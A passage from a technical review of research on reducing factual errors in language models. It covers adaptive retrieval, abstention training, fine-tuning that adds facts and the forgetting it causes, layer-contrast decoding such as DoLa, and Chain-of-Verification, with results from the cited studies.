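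Chen, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *PAIRS*, base the decision on the model's own answers instead.

1. The model answers the question directly.
2. It writes a passage of background text from memory and answers again with that passage in the prompt.
3. If the two answers agree, the system returns the answer without searching.
4. If they differ, the system searches twice, once with the question and once with the model's passage. It keeps the documents that best match both.

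Across six question sets, PAIRS searched for documents on about 75 percent of questions and answered 35.0 percent of all questions exactly right, compared with 33.7 percent for standard retrieval and 21.2 percent without documents. When the system searched for every question and chose documents by the same method, it scored 35.6 percent. The improvement over standard retrieval therefore came from choosing better documents, while skipping searches saved work but slightly lowered accuracy. On the quarter of questions where PAIRS skipped the search, searching would have raised accuracy by about 2 points.

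Checking whether two answers match is a form of confidence check, so PAIRS will probably miss the errors that such checks usually miss. If the model is asked for Barack Obama's birthplace and his strong association with Chicago produces "Chicago" both times, the system will not look it up. A developer can also train a program to decide whether to retrieve documents. *R³AG* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains one to choose among eight retrievers or no retrieval, based partly on which choice led to correct answers. This accounts for documents that are relevant but still mislead the model.

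### Training a reader to answer only from evidence

After a search fails, the model must either answer or decline. In *Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) train the model to answer only when the documents support an answer. They attribute the tendency to answer anyway to training examples that always include an answer, as Zhang and colleagues do with R-Tuning.

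Their training data shows the model each question with three sets of documents. C⁺ contains the supporting documents, C± adds distracting ones, and C⁰ contains only the distracting ones. Training minimises

L = ℓ(g | C⁺) + ℓ(g | C±) + ½ ℓ(a₀ | C⁰)

where g is the correct answer, a₀ is the reply "Insufficient information." and ℓ is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to a reply. The first two terms reward giving the correct answer when support is present, even alongside conflicting text. The third rewards declining when the support is missing. Because the question and the distracting documents stay the same, the model has to learn from the presence or absence of evidence.

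The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on about 2,150 of these triplets and tested it on four question sets.

| Qwen3-8B | Correct when supported | Answered when unsupported | Same, TriviaQA only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to abstain, no training | 30% | 33% | 99.6% |
| Training without the third term | 66% | 100% | 100% |
| Third term with unrelated documents | 66% | 67% | 99% |
| Full method | 66% | 0% | 0% |

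The full method stopped the unsupported answers and kept almost all the supported ones. It worked equally well on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Instructing the model to abstain failed almost completely on TriviaQA. Li, Guo and colleagues point out that this is where the model is most likely to have an answer in memory.

However, this training also makes the model decline to give correct answers that the retrieved documents don't support. If the retriever missed every page about Greenland's national animal, the trained model should reply "Insufficient information." even if it could have said "polar bear" from memory. That may suit a legal or medical service that must cite its sources, but for general questions it is over-refusal.

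On PopQA, the paragraph retrieved for GPT-3 didn't contain the answer for about 58 of every 100 questions. GPT-3 got about 6 of these right and 52 wrong. Declining all 58 would have prevented the 52 errors but lost the 6 correct answers. Answering from memory, without the paragraph, would have given about 13 correct answers and 45 wrong ones.

The trained model was also much better at detecting when evidence was missing entirely than when it was incomplete. When Li, Guo and colleagues left one supporting document in place but removed the others the answer required, the model still answered 83 percent of the time. Such a model might well name the village as the surveyor's birthplace if it were given only the document about the father's mill.

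## Adding new facts by fine-tuning

A retrieval system looks up the land surveyor's birthplace each time someone asks for it. Knowledge injection instead puts the fact into the model's weights, usually by fine-tuning. The model can learn new facts this way, but it often begins to miss some questions it used to answer correctly.

### Old facts lost while learning new ones

Gekhman and colleagues measured this with the PaLM 2-S questions they had sorted into four grades. They fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, then tested it on questions about other facts, which it could answer only from what it had learned before fine-tuning.

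The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Test accuracy peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the training data, when the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. Leaving out the unknown examples made almost no difference at that point. After 50 passes, the model had learned every example, and the unknown ones had clearly lowered its accuracy. When half of the examples were unknown, accuracy fell from 43.0 percent at the peak to 38.8 percent. When all of the examples were unknown, it fell from 37.5 to 25.8 percent, and accuracy on highly known facts dropped from 95.6 to 55.8 percent.

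A simple formula fits the results well:

accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Here k and u are the known and unknown examples the model has learned so far, each as a share of the whole training set. Learning an unknown fact therefore hurts about as much as learning a known one helps. Learning unknown facts also did harm on kinds of question absent from the training data, but less (3.0 rather than 8.3).

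Developers can limit the damage by stopping training early or by leaving out unknown facts. Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know", as in R-Tuning. After 50 passes, a model trained this way got about 34 of every 100 questions right and 21 wrong, compared with 39 right and 61 wrong for the model trained on the facts. None of these precautions would teach a model new facts, such as where the surveyor was born.

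In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to teach a model new facts without making it forget old ones. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 facts it always got right under 20 different prompts and 8,000 it never got right. The facts were of four types, such as which country a place is in. They kept another set of well-known facts out of the training data to measure what the model forgot.

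In the first one or two passes, the model learned the question format, and accuracy on the held-out facts reached 93 percent. Accuracy then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new facts. It stayed stable when the researchers left the new facts out, so fine-tuning itself did not cause the drop. Accuracy fell further on facts that the model had known less securely, from about 64 to 43 percent.

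Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many similar facts the model already knew well. It learned about 7,600 new facts. If it knew more than about 50,000 similar facts well and lost 15 percent of them, it would lose more than it gained.

### Two repairs

One repair is to train only the attention layers and keep the MLPs fixed. Other research suggests that MLPs store much of a model's factual knowledge, while attention matters more for learning a task.

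| Qwen2.5-1.5B | New facts answered correctly | Held-out known facts answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Training the MLPs only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Training the attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning without the new facts | – | 95.8% |

Training only the attention layers protects the old facts because it stops the model from learning the new ones. This suits developers who want to teach a style or format using data that also contains unfamiliar facts. Restricting training to these layers was not enough for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, so Kaplan and colleagues had to train only one weight matrix in each attention layer.

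The other repair, self-distillation, does let the model learn new facts. The researchers first train the model on the known facts for one pass, so that it learns the question format. They keep a fixed copy of this model as the "teacher", then continue training on all 16,000 facts with the loss

L = L_task + λ · L_distill

L_task is the usual loss, which is low when the model gives the training answer a high probability. L_distill is low when the model's probabilities stay close to the teacher's. For each token position, it is

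τ² · KL( softmax(z_T / τ) ‖ softmax(z_S / τ) )

averaged over the positions. Here z_T and z_S are the scores that the teacher and the model in training give to every possible next token, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The weight λ was 1. The temperature τ was 0.5, which makes the likeliest tokens count for more.

With this loss, the model learned nearly as many new facts as before, and accuracy on the held-out facts ended only about 2 points below its peak. Results were similar on the two larger models. The penalty uses only the training questions, so a developer does not need to list the facts that should be protected.

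Directly limiting changes to the weights worked less well. Kaplan and colleagues tried several such methods, including LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, but none kept accuracy on the held-out facts above 84 percent without preventing the model from learning the new ones. The penalty seems to help by keeping the probabilities of likely answers in place. Applying it only to the teacher's 76 most likely tokens worked about as well as applying it to all of them, while applying it to 76 random tokens did not help.

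They also fine-tuned the 1.5B model on 15,000 ordinary instructions and replies. After ordinary training, accuracy on known facts was 7.4 points below the best that any run reached. The gap was 1.7 points for self-distillation and 0.9 for training only the attention layers. This test had only 229 questions, and ordinary training lowered accuracy by just 2.6 points from where it started, so the benefit of the other two methods on everyday data may be fairly small.

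### Why new facts displace old ones

Kaplan and colleagues considered three explanations. Training on unknown facts might teach the model to guess. The model might run out of room to store facts. Or new facts might interfere with stored facts that the model represents in a similar way.

One experiment compared two kinds of invented places, each assigned to a real country. Some had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all the new facts in both cases. Learning a million facts about the name-like places lowered accuracy on held-out facts by 39 points, while learning a million about the places with random identifiers lowered it by about 4.

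A million random identifiers did less damage than a million invented names, which suggests that the model had not run out of room. Intermediate cases, in which the researchers replaced one or two pieces of each invented name with pieces of random identifiers, also suggest this. Before any fine-tuning, the researchers measured how similar the model's internal representations of these mixed names were to those of real cities.

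| 10,000 invented places | Similarity to real cities (cosine) | Accuracy lost on held-out facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Names with two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Names with one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Names built from real ones | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Their explanation treats the model as a memory that links a vector k for each subject to a vector u for each answer. Suppose the model trains on a new subject j with answer a. To a first approximation, the score of any answer y for an old subject h then changes by

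η · ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ · ⟨k_j, k_h⟩

where η is the learning rate, ū is the average answer vector under the model's current prediction, and angle brackets give a number that is large when two vectors point the same way. If the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, it also becomes a little more likely to place Milan in Greece, because the vectors for Bergadena and Milan are similar. A random identifier has a less similar vector, so the last factor is smaller and Milan is mostly unaffected.

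The experiment is weaker evidence against the idea that the model learns to guess. A model might learn to guess about anything that looks like a place name and treat random identifiers as a separate case. Training on Bergadena would then also cause more errors on real cities. The distinction may not matter much in practice, because developers mostly want to add facts about people and places with ordinary names. The surveyor's name, for example, would probably share pieces with thousands of others.

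The wording of the question matters as well as the name. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on reasoning questions about invented people, then tested it on other questions about people it already knew. Accuracy fell by 17 to 19 points when the test questions were worded much like the training questions, and by 6 to 7 points when they were worded differently. Whether the questions had the same meaning made little difference. They also found that the model's attention to the person's name weakened as it trained on new facts, which could explain why it confused one person with another.

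### Injection at scale

In the experiments so far, the models saw each new fact in one or a few fixed wordings. *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* describes a method that gives the model many different texts about each fact. The model reads a document and proposes ways to study it, such as putting events on a timeline or linking them to related facts. It then writes new text in each of these ways, and the researchers train it on that text.

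They tested this with Llama 3.1 8B on 3,449 Wikipedia-sourced questions from SimpleQA, a difficult set of factual questions. Without further training, the model got 7 percent right. Training on the Wikipedia pages raised this to 16 percent, on paraphrases to 26 percent, and on generated questions and answers to 48 percent. Active Reading reached 66 percent, using about 4 billion generated words. The original model scored the same when given the right page in its prompt, although a larger model given the page scored 91 percent. On a set of questions about company filings, Active Reading scored 27 percent, while the original model given the right document scored 44 percent, so retrieval kept an advantage there.

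The method became less effective as the researchers added other Wikipedia pages to the training data. When asked who won a certain award in 2010, one model named Geoffrey Hinton, who had won it in another year. The researchers restored the lost accuracy by using a much higher learning rate and mixing in as much ordinary pretraining text as generated text. It isn't clear why the pretraining text helped the model learn new facts as well as keep old ones.

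With this recipe, the researchers generated a trillion tokens from all of Wikipedia and trained a model called WikiExpert. Its score on the full SimpleQA set rose from 7.3 to 23.5 percent. Accuracy also rose slightly on Natural Questions (from 29.0 to 31.2 percent) and TriviaQA (from 64.3 to 68.5 percent). Large-scale injection therefore doesn't have to make a model worse overall, although the model could still have lost many individual facts despite the higher averages.

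Some of these facts may not have been new to the model. Wikipedia was almost certainly in Llama's pretraining data, so some of the errors that Active Reading fixed may have been recall failures. Running the original-context test of Calderon and colleagues on the model before Active Reading would show how many of them were.

### Training only on what the model knows

Developers who fine-tune a model to follow instructions often don't want to add facts at all, but their example replies contain some anyway. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, compared four ways of limiting the replies to what the model already knows:

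- **FLAME** replaces the human-written reply with the base model's own.
- **UNIT-cut** deletes claims to which the base model gives a low probability.
- **Evidence Rewrite** starts from the base model's own reply and removes claims that Wikipedia doesn't support.
- **Recall Rewrite** starts from the human reply and removes claims that the base model can't recall consistently. It tests each claim with five questions and two answers to each.

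They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 3,468 conversations and asked each resulting model for biographies of 500 people. The last column below is calculated from their counts of supported claims and the share of all claims that were supported.

| Training data | Biographies refused | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original replies | 4 | 5,061 | about 9,000 |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | about 9,800 |
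| UNIT-cut | 3 | 5,043 | about 6,100 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | about 5,000 |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | about 2,000 |

UNIT-cut removed about a third of the unsupported claims and hardly any supported ones. Recall Rewrite removed far more unsupported claims but also half of the supported ones, mainly because the model refused to write half of the biographies. Becker and colleagues' main score counts a refusal as fully correct, which is how Recall Rewrite raises it from 34 to 76 percent. However, they report that nearly all of the refusals were for people about whom the ordinary model made things up.

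FLAME's failure fits the distinction between knowing a fact and producing a claim. The base model's replies contain hallucinations, so training on them reinforces those false claims.

In a further test, the researchers kept the number of answers and refusals in the training data fixed and changed only which factual claims the answers contained. When all of the claims were already part of the model's knowledge, 52 percent of what it wrote in biographies was supported, and it refused 214 biography requests. When half of them were, 39.5 percent was supported and it refused 13 requests. When none were, 39 percent was supported and it refused 4.

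It is surprising that there is no real difference between half and none if each unknown claim does a fixed amount of harm, as the formula of Gekhman and colleagues suggests. This is probably because the 302 refusals in the training data teach the model when to refuse only if the answers stay within its knowledge. When the answers also contain unknown claims, the model is trained both to refuse and to answer when it doesn't know.

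This result makes learned guessing look more important than the experiment with invented places did, but the two experiments measured different errors. Kaplan and colleagues tested facts that the model had learned before fine-tuning, while many of the biographies concerned people about whom it had learned little. Interference may explain most of the errors on known facts, and learned guessing may explain many of the errors on unknown ones.

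Fine-tuning a model only on the facts it knows best can make it worse at recalling others. When Kaplan and colleagues trained on only highly known facts, accuracy on weakly known ones fell from about 16 percent to 4 or 5 percent. In the earlier experiment on PaLM 2-S, training on "maybe known" facts gave better overall accuracy than training on highly known ones (43.6 against 40.5 percent). Training on facts a model knows less well seems to help it recall similar ones.

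### Whether the old facts are erased

Fine-tuning creates errors from ignorance if it erases old facts, but errors despite knowledge if it only makes them harder to recall, and these may need a different remedy. A drop in accuracy doesn't show which has happened. Kaplan and colleagues note that some of the accuracy losses they found may be failures of recall.

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, proposed that performance often drops after new training because the model gets worse at applying its knowledge to the task, not because it loses the knowledge. Dang and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They trained a model on new facts, then on a final batch of known facts that made up 20 percent of the training data. On test facts that were in neither batch, the model was nearly as accurate as one trained only on known facts.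 Accuracy improved even for types of fact that the final batch did not cover. Training on one person's university can't teach the model another person's birth year, so the model must have retained those facts. But this model had only three passes of training, probably too few to learn most of the new facts, and longer training might do more lasting damage.

In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, on invented people with randomly assigned employers and cities. During training, they tracked its recall of facts it already knew. Recall of these old facts collapsed while the model had learned almost none of the new ones. It then recovered as the model learned the new facts, although no old fact appeared in the fine-tuning data. After that, recall of the old facts slowly declined again.

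Their explanation is that the new answers lie in a region of the vocabulary that the old answers don't use. Early training pushes the representations of all subjects, old and new, in a common direction that favours this region. The model then favours the new answers over the old ones even for old subjects, but the representations of the old facts hardly move relative to each other. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the common push interferes with them too, and training reverses it. But changes specific to each old fact keep accumulating and cause the slow decline.

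The model did not recover the old facts when the new facts paired real products with their manufacturers. A car model hints at a carmaker, so the common push stayed useful and training never reversed it. Palit and colleagues then edited the weights directly. They subtracted the direction of largest change from the total change in each weight matrix. This restored most of the old facts, while subtracting a random direction of the same size restored none. The edited model also lost some new facts, but it recalled more old facts than an unedited model that had learned the same number of new ones.

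These results don't settle what happened in Kaplan and colleagues' experiment, where old and new facts shared the same countries and languages as answers. In Palit and colleagues' controlled tests, new facts whose answers overlapped with those of the old ones caused a slow, lasting loss of the old facts instead of a reversible collapse. Dang and colleagues' old and new facts also shared answers, and most of the old ones came back, but the training was much shorter. Applying the weight edit to the model that had learned 8,000 new facts would be a useful next step.

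Longer training seems to turn hidden facts into lost ones. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes a network that learned the rules of an artificial grammar and was then trained without some of them. After a short period of this, it relearned most of the missing rules much faster than a new network would, but after a long period most of that advantage was gone.

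Facts added by fine-tuning are also easy to lose. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts one after another, including that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled. When they trained the model on a repeated statement of each fact, it ended up answering 1 percent of questions about the first nineteen facts correctly. With 24 varied examples per fact, it answered 46 percent correctly. Varied training on later facts protected the earlier ones, but how the researchers had taught a fact itself made no clear difference to whether the model kept it.

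In 54 cases, the model could no longer answer any test question about a fact it had been taught by repetition. Yet it still gave the original statement a higher probability than before training, typically keeping about 69 percent of the gain in log probability. About the same share of its wrong answers contained content from a fact it had learned later. This suggests that newer facts were blocking recall of older ones that the model still held. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is indirect, because they did not show that anything could bring the old answers back. Training on other invented statements might also have made all such statements more probable.

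A developer who finds new errors after fine-tuning can therefore reasonably try a short round of training on other known facts before reteaching the lost ones. If accuracy returns on facts that were not in that round, the errors were failures of recall. Including the most important facts in the original fine-tuning data is safer still. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026), fine-tuning on biomedical terms made a model lose 24 of the 43 term identifiers it had known, but it was much less likely to lose those included in the fine-tuning data.

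## Decoding that contrasts a model's layers

Factuality decoding changes how a model picks its next word. It is meant to bring out facts already in the weights, including those that fine-tuning has hidden but not erased. *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) proposed one of the best-known methods, Decoding by Contrasting Layers. It is a form of contrastive decoding, one of the three main groups of recent methods in the survey *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026). Contrastive methods compare two sets of predictions and favour words that are more likely in one than in the other. Earlier versions compared a large model with a small one, whereas DoLa compares two layers of the same model.

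### How DoLa scores words

A model turns the activations of its last layer into a probability for every possible next token. Applying the same calculation to an earlier layer gives a rough prediction of the next token at that layer. When Chuang and colleagues did this with LLaMA-7B, the predictions for words like "was" settled by the middle layers, but those for names and dates kept changing until the last few. In their illustration, the model has to name the capital of Washington State. The probability of "Seattle" stays about the same across layers, while that of "Olympia" rises in the later ones.

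At each step, DoLa compares the final layer, N, with an early layer, M. It chooses M from a preset range of layers as the one whose predictions differ most from the final layer's, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If q_N(x) and q_M(x) are the probabilities of word x in the two layers, its score is

F(x) = ln( q_N(x) / q_M(x) ) if q_N(x) ≥ α · max q_N

and minus infinity otherwise. The condition is a plausibility cut-off. Chuang and colleagues set α to 0.1, so a word must have at least a tenth of the top word's probability in the final layer.

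Suppose a model is about to name Greenland's national animal and only two words pass the cut-off. The numbers are invented.

| Next word | Early layer | Final layer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Arctic" | 0.30 | 0.40 | ln(0.40 / 0.30) ≈ 0.29 |
| "polar" | 0.05 | 0.35 | ln(0.35 / 0.05) ≈ 1.95 |

Ordinary decoding would choose "Arctic" and probably continue with "fox". DoLa chooses "polar", because its probability rose sevenfold between the two layers.

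If "polar" had reached only 0.01 in the final layer, it would have fallen below the cut-off of 0.04 and DoLa would have ignored it. DoLa has the cut-off because very small probabilities are unreliable. Without it, a nonsense word that rose from 0.00001 to 0.001 would score 4.6 and beat both others.

Contrasting layers can't supply a missing fact. If the model never learned the land surveyor's birthplace, the right town may well miss the cut-off, and a lower cut-off wouldn't help, because nothing would raise that town's probability more than the others'. The cut-off can also exclude a fact the model has learned, if the right word has a low probability given the prompt.

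DoLa can also make a correct answer lose to a wrong one, because an answer that already has a high probability in the early layers has little room to rise. If the probability of "polar" rose from 0.50 in an early layer to 0.55 in the final layer, and that of "Arctic" rose from 0.02 to 0.06, "Arctic" would just pass the cut-off and win with a score of 1.10 to 0.10.

### Original results and later tests

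Chuang and colleagues mainly tested the first LLaMA models. The table shows their results on TruthfulQA, where "I have no comment" counts as truthful.

| Without DoLa → with DoLa | Truthful and informative | Truthful | "I have no comment" |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 26.9 → 40.8% | 30.4 → 42.1% | 2.9 → 0.6% |
| LLaMA-13B | 32.4 → 44.6% | 38.8 → 48.8% | 6.7 → 2.1% |
| LLaMA-33B | 31.7 → 49.1% | 62.5 → 56.4% | 38.1 → 8.2% |
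| LLaMA-65B | 34.8 → 49.2% | 50.2 → 54.3% | 19.1 → 4.8% |

The first column improved by 12 to 17 points, but LLaMA-33B improved only because it declined less often, which is roughly the opposite of what abstention training does. Its share of untruthful replies rose from 37.5 to 43.6 percent. For example, when asked about the effects of red shoes, it replied "I have no comment" without DoLa, but with DoLa it answered that they make it harder to hide.

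The method slowed the models by only 1 to 8 percent. Choosing the early layer at random gave worse results than ordinary decoding, so the gains depended on which early layer was used.

These gains mostly failed to carry over to newer models. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested DoLa on ten models from seven families, using the best settings they found for each. They measured how often a model gave the highest probability to the one correct option in a TruthfulQA question. Accuracy rose for two models (from 26 to 32 percent for the original LLaMA-7B and from 23 to 26 percent for Pythia-6.9B), stayed the same for five and fell for three. It fell most for Qwen 2 72B, from 44 to 39 percent.

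They also found a scoring problem in the original multiple-choice results. To score an option, researchers add up the logarithms of its words' probabilities. Chuang and colleagues instead added up DoLa's log ratios without first turning them back into probabilities. A log ratio can be positive, so an option's length alone could raise or lower its score. Correcting this reduced the share of probability that LLaMA-7B gave to true options from 64 to 52 percent, still well above the 41 percent without DoLa.

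The choice of early layer may be part of the problem. Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai (2026) found in *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* that DoLa chose layer 16 of LLaMA-7B for more than 80 percent of TruthfulQA predictions, although it can choose a different layer for each word. They kept DoLa's score but chose the layer by its attention to earlier words. They tried three rules, which choose the layer whose attention differs most from the final layer's, is most spread out, or is most concentrated.

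For LLaMA-7B, the last rule raised the share of probability on true options from 56.5 to 62.8 percent, but the model's top choice was right 33.4 percent of the time, compared with 34.6 percent with DoLa. On Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B, the new rules changed the TruthfulQA scores by half a point or less.

Sakai and colleagues also report that ordinary DoLa raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 30.8 to 35.1 percent, but Da Silva and colleagues found no change for the same model. Sakai and colleagues followed the original evaluation procedure, so the scoring problem may explain the difference.

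The results for LLaMA-33B depend heavily on the choice of layer. Replacing DoLa's rule with the one for spread-out attention changed 87 of the 817 top choices from wrong to right and 111 from right to wrong. If DoLa mainly brought out facts stored in the model, the two rules would probably agree more often.

Researchers also disagree about whether DoLa's basic assumption is correct. *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts* (2024) reports that the probability of a correctly recalled answer usually jumps in the middle-to-late layers, while wrong answers show no clear jump and often appear in the early layers. DoLa relies on this difference. Da Silva and colleagues, however, found that the probabilities of right and wrong answers to TruthfulQA questions begin to rise at the same layer, so comparing that layer with an earlier one does little to distinguish them. A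 model may recall the misconceptions in TruthfulQA in much the same way as facts. A later method, *PruneCD* (2025), compares the model with a copy that lacks some of its layers instead of using early layers.

### Lookup and selection failures

A model can have the information it needs and still fail at different stages of answering. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two such stages. MLPs in the lower layers look up the subject's attributes, and attention in the upper layers selects the attribute that answers the question.

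To find out which stage had failed, they read the MLP outputs at the subject's name as predictions of the next word. They counted an error as a selection failure if the right answer ranked in the top 1 percent of the vocabulary in at least one layer (the top 320 tokens for Llama-2), and as a lookup failure otherwise. On fill-in-the-blank facts, selection failures made up 78 percent of errors by Llama-2-7B, 70 percent by Pythia, and 33 percent by GPT-J, an older model.

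A lookup failure doesn't necessarily mean the model lacks the fact, because another prompt might have led the model to find it. A selection failure also doesn't prove that the model knows the fact, since "Paris" could rank in the top 320 tokens for a French footballer because he is French, even if the model never learned where he was born. DoLa should still do better on selection failures, because the right answer is more likely to be among the candidates.

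No study seems to have measured DoLa separately on errors from ignorance and errors despite knowledge, as *HACK* did for steering. Yu and colleagues come closest. They tested DoLa on paraphrases of questions each model had got wrong and on the original wording of questions it had got right, but they did not sort the errors by type.

| With DoLa | Natural Questions: errors corrected | Natural Questions: correct answers kept | TruthfulQA: errors corrected | TruthfulQA: correct answers kept |
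|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 27.0% | 69.6% | 43.4% | 81.0% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 23.8% | 66.5% | 46.6% | 88.4% |
| GPT-J | 16.8% | 71.7% | 37.9% | 90.0% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that DoLa does little for Natural Questions because the models often lack the knowledge to answer them. This agrees with the argument for matching, but the two tests also differed in format, since the models wrote their own answers to Natural Questions and only ranked the supplied options for TruthfulQA. Some of the corrections may also come from the paraphrasing. Putting five solved examples in the prompt instead of using DoLa corrected about as many errors on Natural Questions (14 to 28 percent) and usually lost far fewer correct answers.

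Selection failures are also easier to correct by accident. When Yu and colleagues added random noise to the subject's name, the model favoured the right answer over its wrong one in 55 percent of noise samples for selection failures and 14 percent for lookup failures. A remedy could therefore do better on selection failures without being any better at identifying the right answer, which is also a problem for the steering experiments.

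### Overshadowed facts

Some selection failures occur because one part of a question dominates another. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that names Yoshua Bengio, a man, when asked for female researchers in deep learning. They call this knowledge overshadowing. If a question contains conditions A and B, then A overshadows B when

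p(answer | A and B) ≈ p(answer | A)

so that B has almost no effect on the answer.

They link this to imbalances in the training text. In one experiment, they trained models on artificial events and asked where each had happened. When common examples outnumbered rare ones by 10 to 1, Llama-2-7B gave the common answer to rare questions 51 percent as often as it answered common questions correctly. At 100 to 1, the figure was 74 percent. In a follow-up, *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that this relative rate grows with the logarithm of the imbalance, so each tenfold increase in the imbalance adds about the same amount.

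They also developed a decoding method, CoDA, for this kind of error. It masks words in the question to find one that the model is neglecting, then scores each possible next word y by

ln p(y | full question) − ln p(y | question with that word masked)

If "Bengio" is just as likely without "female" in the question, its score is about zero, and a name that "female" makes more likely can outrank it. CoDA compares two versions of the question, whereas DoLa compares two layers.

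Zhang and colleagues tested both methods on artificial facts, some about the dates of events and others made of synthetic text.

| Correct answers | Llama-2-7B-chat, dates | Llama-2-7B-chat, synthetic | Mistral-7B, dates | Mistral-7B, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 41.4% | 20.8% | 39.5% | 21.6% |
| DoLa | 53.6% | 31.8% | 51.0% | 34.6% |
| CoDA | 65.0% | 46.8% | 61.2% | 49.5% |

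DoLa removed 14 to 21 percent of the errors and CoDA 33 to 40 percent, after subtracting the correct answers each method spoiled. The facts were artificial, so the models must have learned them from the researchers' own training data. This is probably the best evidence that decoding can bring out facts a model has learned but doesn't normally produce. But Zhang and colleagues did not check whether the models had learned each rare fact, and they had no matching set for comparison of facts absent from the training data.

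### Errors beyond the cut-off

The cut-off also prevents DoLa from correcting a wrong answer to which the model gives a very high probability. If the top word has probability p, no other word can have more than 1 − p. With α at 0.1, another word can pass the cut-off only if 1 − p ≥ 0.1p, so p must be at most about 0.91. If the model gives "Arctic" a probability of 0.95, DoLa must choose "Arctic", even if the model has learned about the polar bear.

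Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, studied errors in which the average probability of the answer's tokens was at least 0.95. In five pairs of models, the instruction-trained version made 10 to 35 times as many such errors as the base version. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DoLa removed 8.3 percent of these errors and kept 97.1 percent of correct answers. Because the 0.95 threshold applies to the average, an answer can still contain a less certain word that DoLa can change.

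A further test covered 24 versions of layer contrast on 200 confident errors and 200 correct answers. One version kept just 1 percent of the correct answers. Among those that kept at least 97 percent, the best gained only two to four answers overall.

Huang and colleagues also measured where the first token of the right answer ranked when the model was confidently wrong. On PopQA, its median rank was 42 for Mistral-7B and 16 for Qwen-8B. On TriviaQA, where the facts are better known, the median ranks were 6 and 5. One would expect this difference if more of the PopQA errors came from missing knowledge.

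A cut-off of one tenth would often exclude the right token even when it ranks high. When the right token ranked between second and fifth, the wrong one was at least 20 times as likely in about 69 percent of cases. A lower cut-off would keep more of the right tokens but also admit a lot of noise. For Mistral-7B, 27 percent of the tokens ranked second to fifth were punctuation or fragments of one or two characters.

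## Checking and re-ranking the model's own answers

DoLa can't choose the right word if the model gives it too low a probability at that step. Self-verification also uses no outside information, but it checks finished answers.

### Chain-of-Verification

Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, proposed an early version with four steps.

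1. The model drafts an answer.
2. It writes questions that would check the facts in the draft.
3. It answers those questions.
4. It writes a final answer that takes the results into account.

In one example, a model is asked to list politicians born in New York, and its draft includes Hillary Clinton. When asked separately where Clinton was born, the model correctly answers Chicago, and it leaves her off the final list. The draft contained an error despite knowledge, because the model could give Clinton's birthplace but didn't use it when writing the draft.

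The third step works better if the prompt leaves out the model's draft. A draft that places Clinton's birth in New York makes "New York" a more likely answer to the checking question, just as a misleading document would. The researchers compared a joint version, which writes the questions and answers in one go with the draft in the prompt, to versions that leave the draft out. The two-step version answers all the questions together in a new prompt, and the factored version gives each question its own prompt.

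| Llama 65B | Correct names in simple lists | Correct names in harder lists | Supported claims in biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 17% | 12% | 56% |
| Joint | 29% | 15% | 61% |
| Two-step | 36% | 21% | – |
| Factored | 32% | 22% | 64% |
| Factored, with an explicit comparison to the draft | – | – | 71% |

Much of this improvement came from deleting claims. In the simple lists, the two-step version cut the average number of wrong names from 2.95 to 0.68, but it also cut the average number of right names from 0.59 to 0.38. Judging by the averages, the best version for biographies removed about half of the unsupported claims and about 5 percent of the supported ones. But on closed-book questions with several short answers, the model found 46 percent of the right answers, up from 38 percent, so checking can also bring out facts that the draft missed.

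About 17 percent of the names in the original lists were correct, but the model answered about 70 percent of the individual checking questions correctly. The tasks differ in difficulty because to list people born in a city, the model must go from the place to the people, while a checking question starts from the person. Dhuliawala and colleagues also found that open questions such as "Where was Clinton born?" worked better than yes/no questions. In their examples, ChatGPT tended to agree with a yes/no question whether or not the claim was true.

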